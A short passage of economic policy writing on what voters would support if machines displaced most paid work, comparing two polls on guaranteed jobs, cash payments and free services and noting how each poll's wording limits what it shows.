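Polls give only indirect evidence about what voters would support. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, Bharat Ramamurti asked how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work. Thirty-nine percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31% chose a universal monthly payment, 6% wanted no general help and 24% weren't sure. The survey didn't offer free services as an option.

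Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* (2026) reports that 58% of American voters think the government's top priority should be to fund new jobs and basic needs such as health care for displaced workers, even if this limits technology companies' profits. The question combines jobs with services, so it doesn't show how many people would support services alone. The organisation campaigns for cash payments and tighter control of corporate power, which may have influenced the wording. Both polls suggest that people care a great deal about work. A scheme that hired displaced workers to provide childcare or drive buses might therefore be more popular than free services without the jobs.
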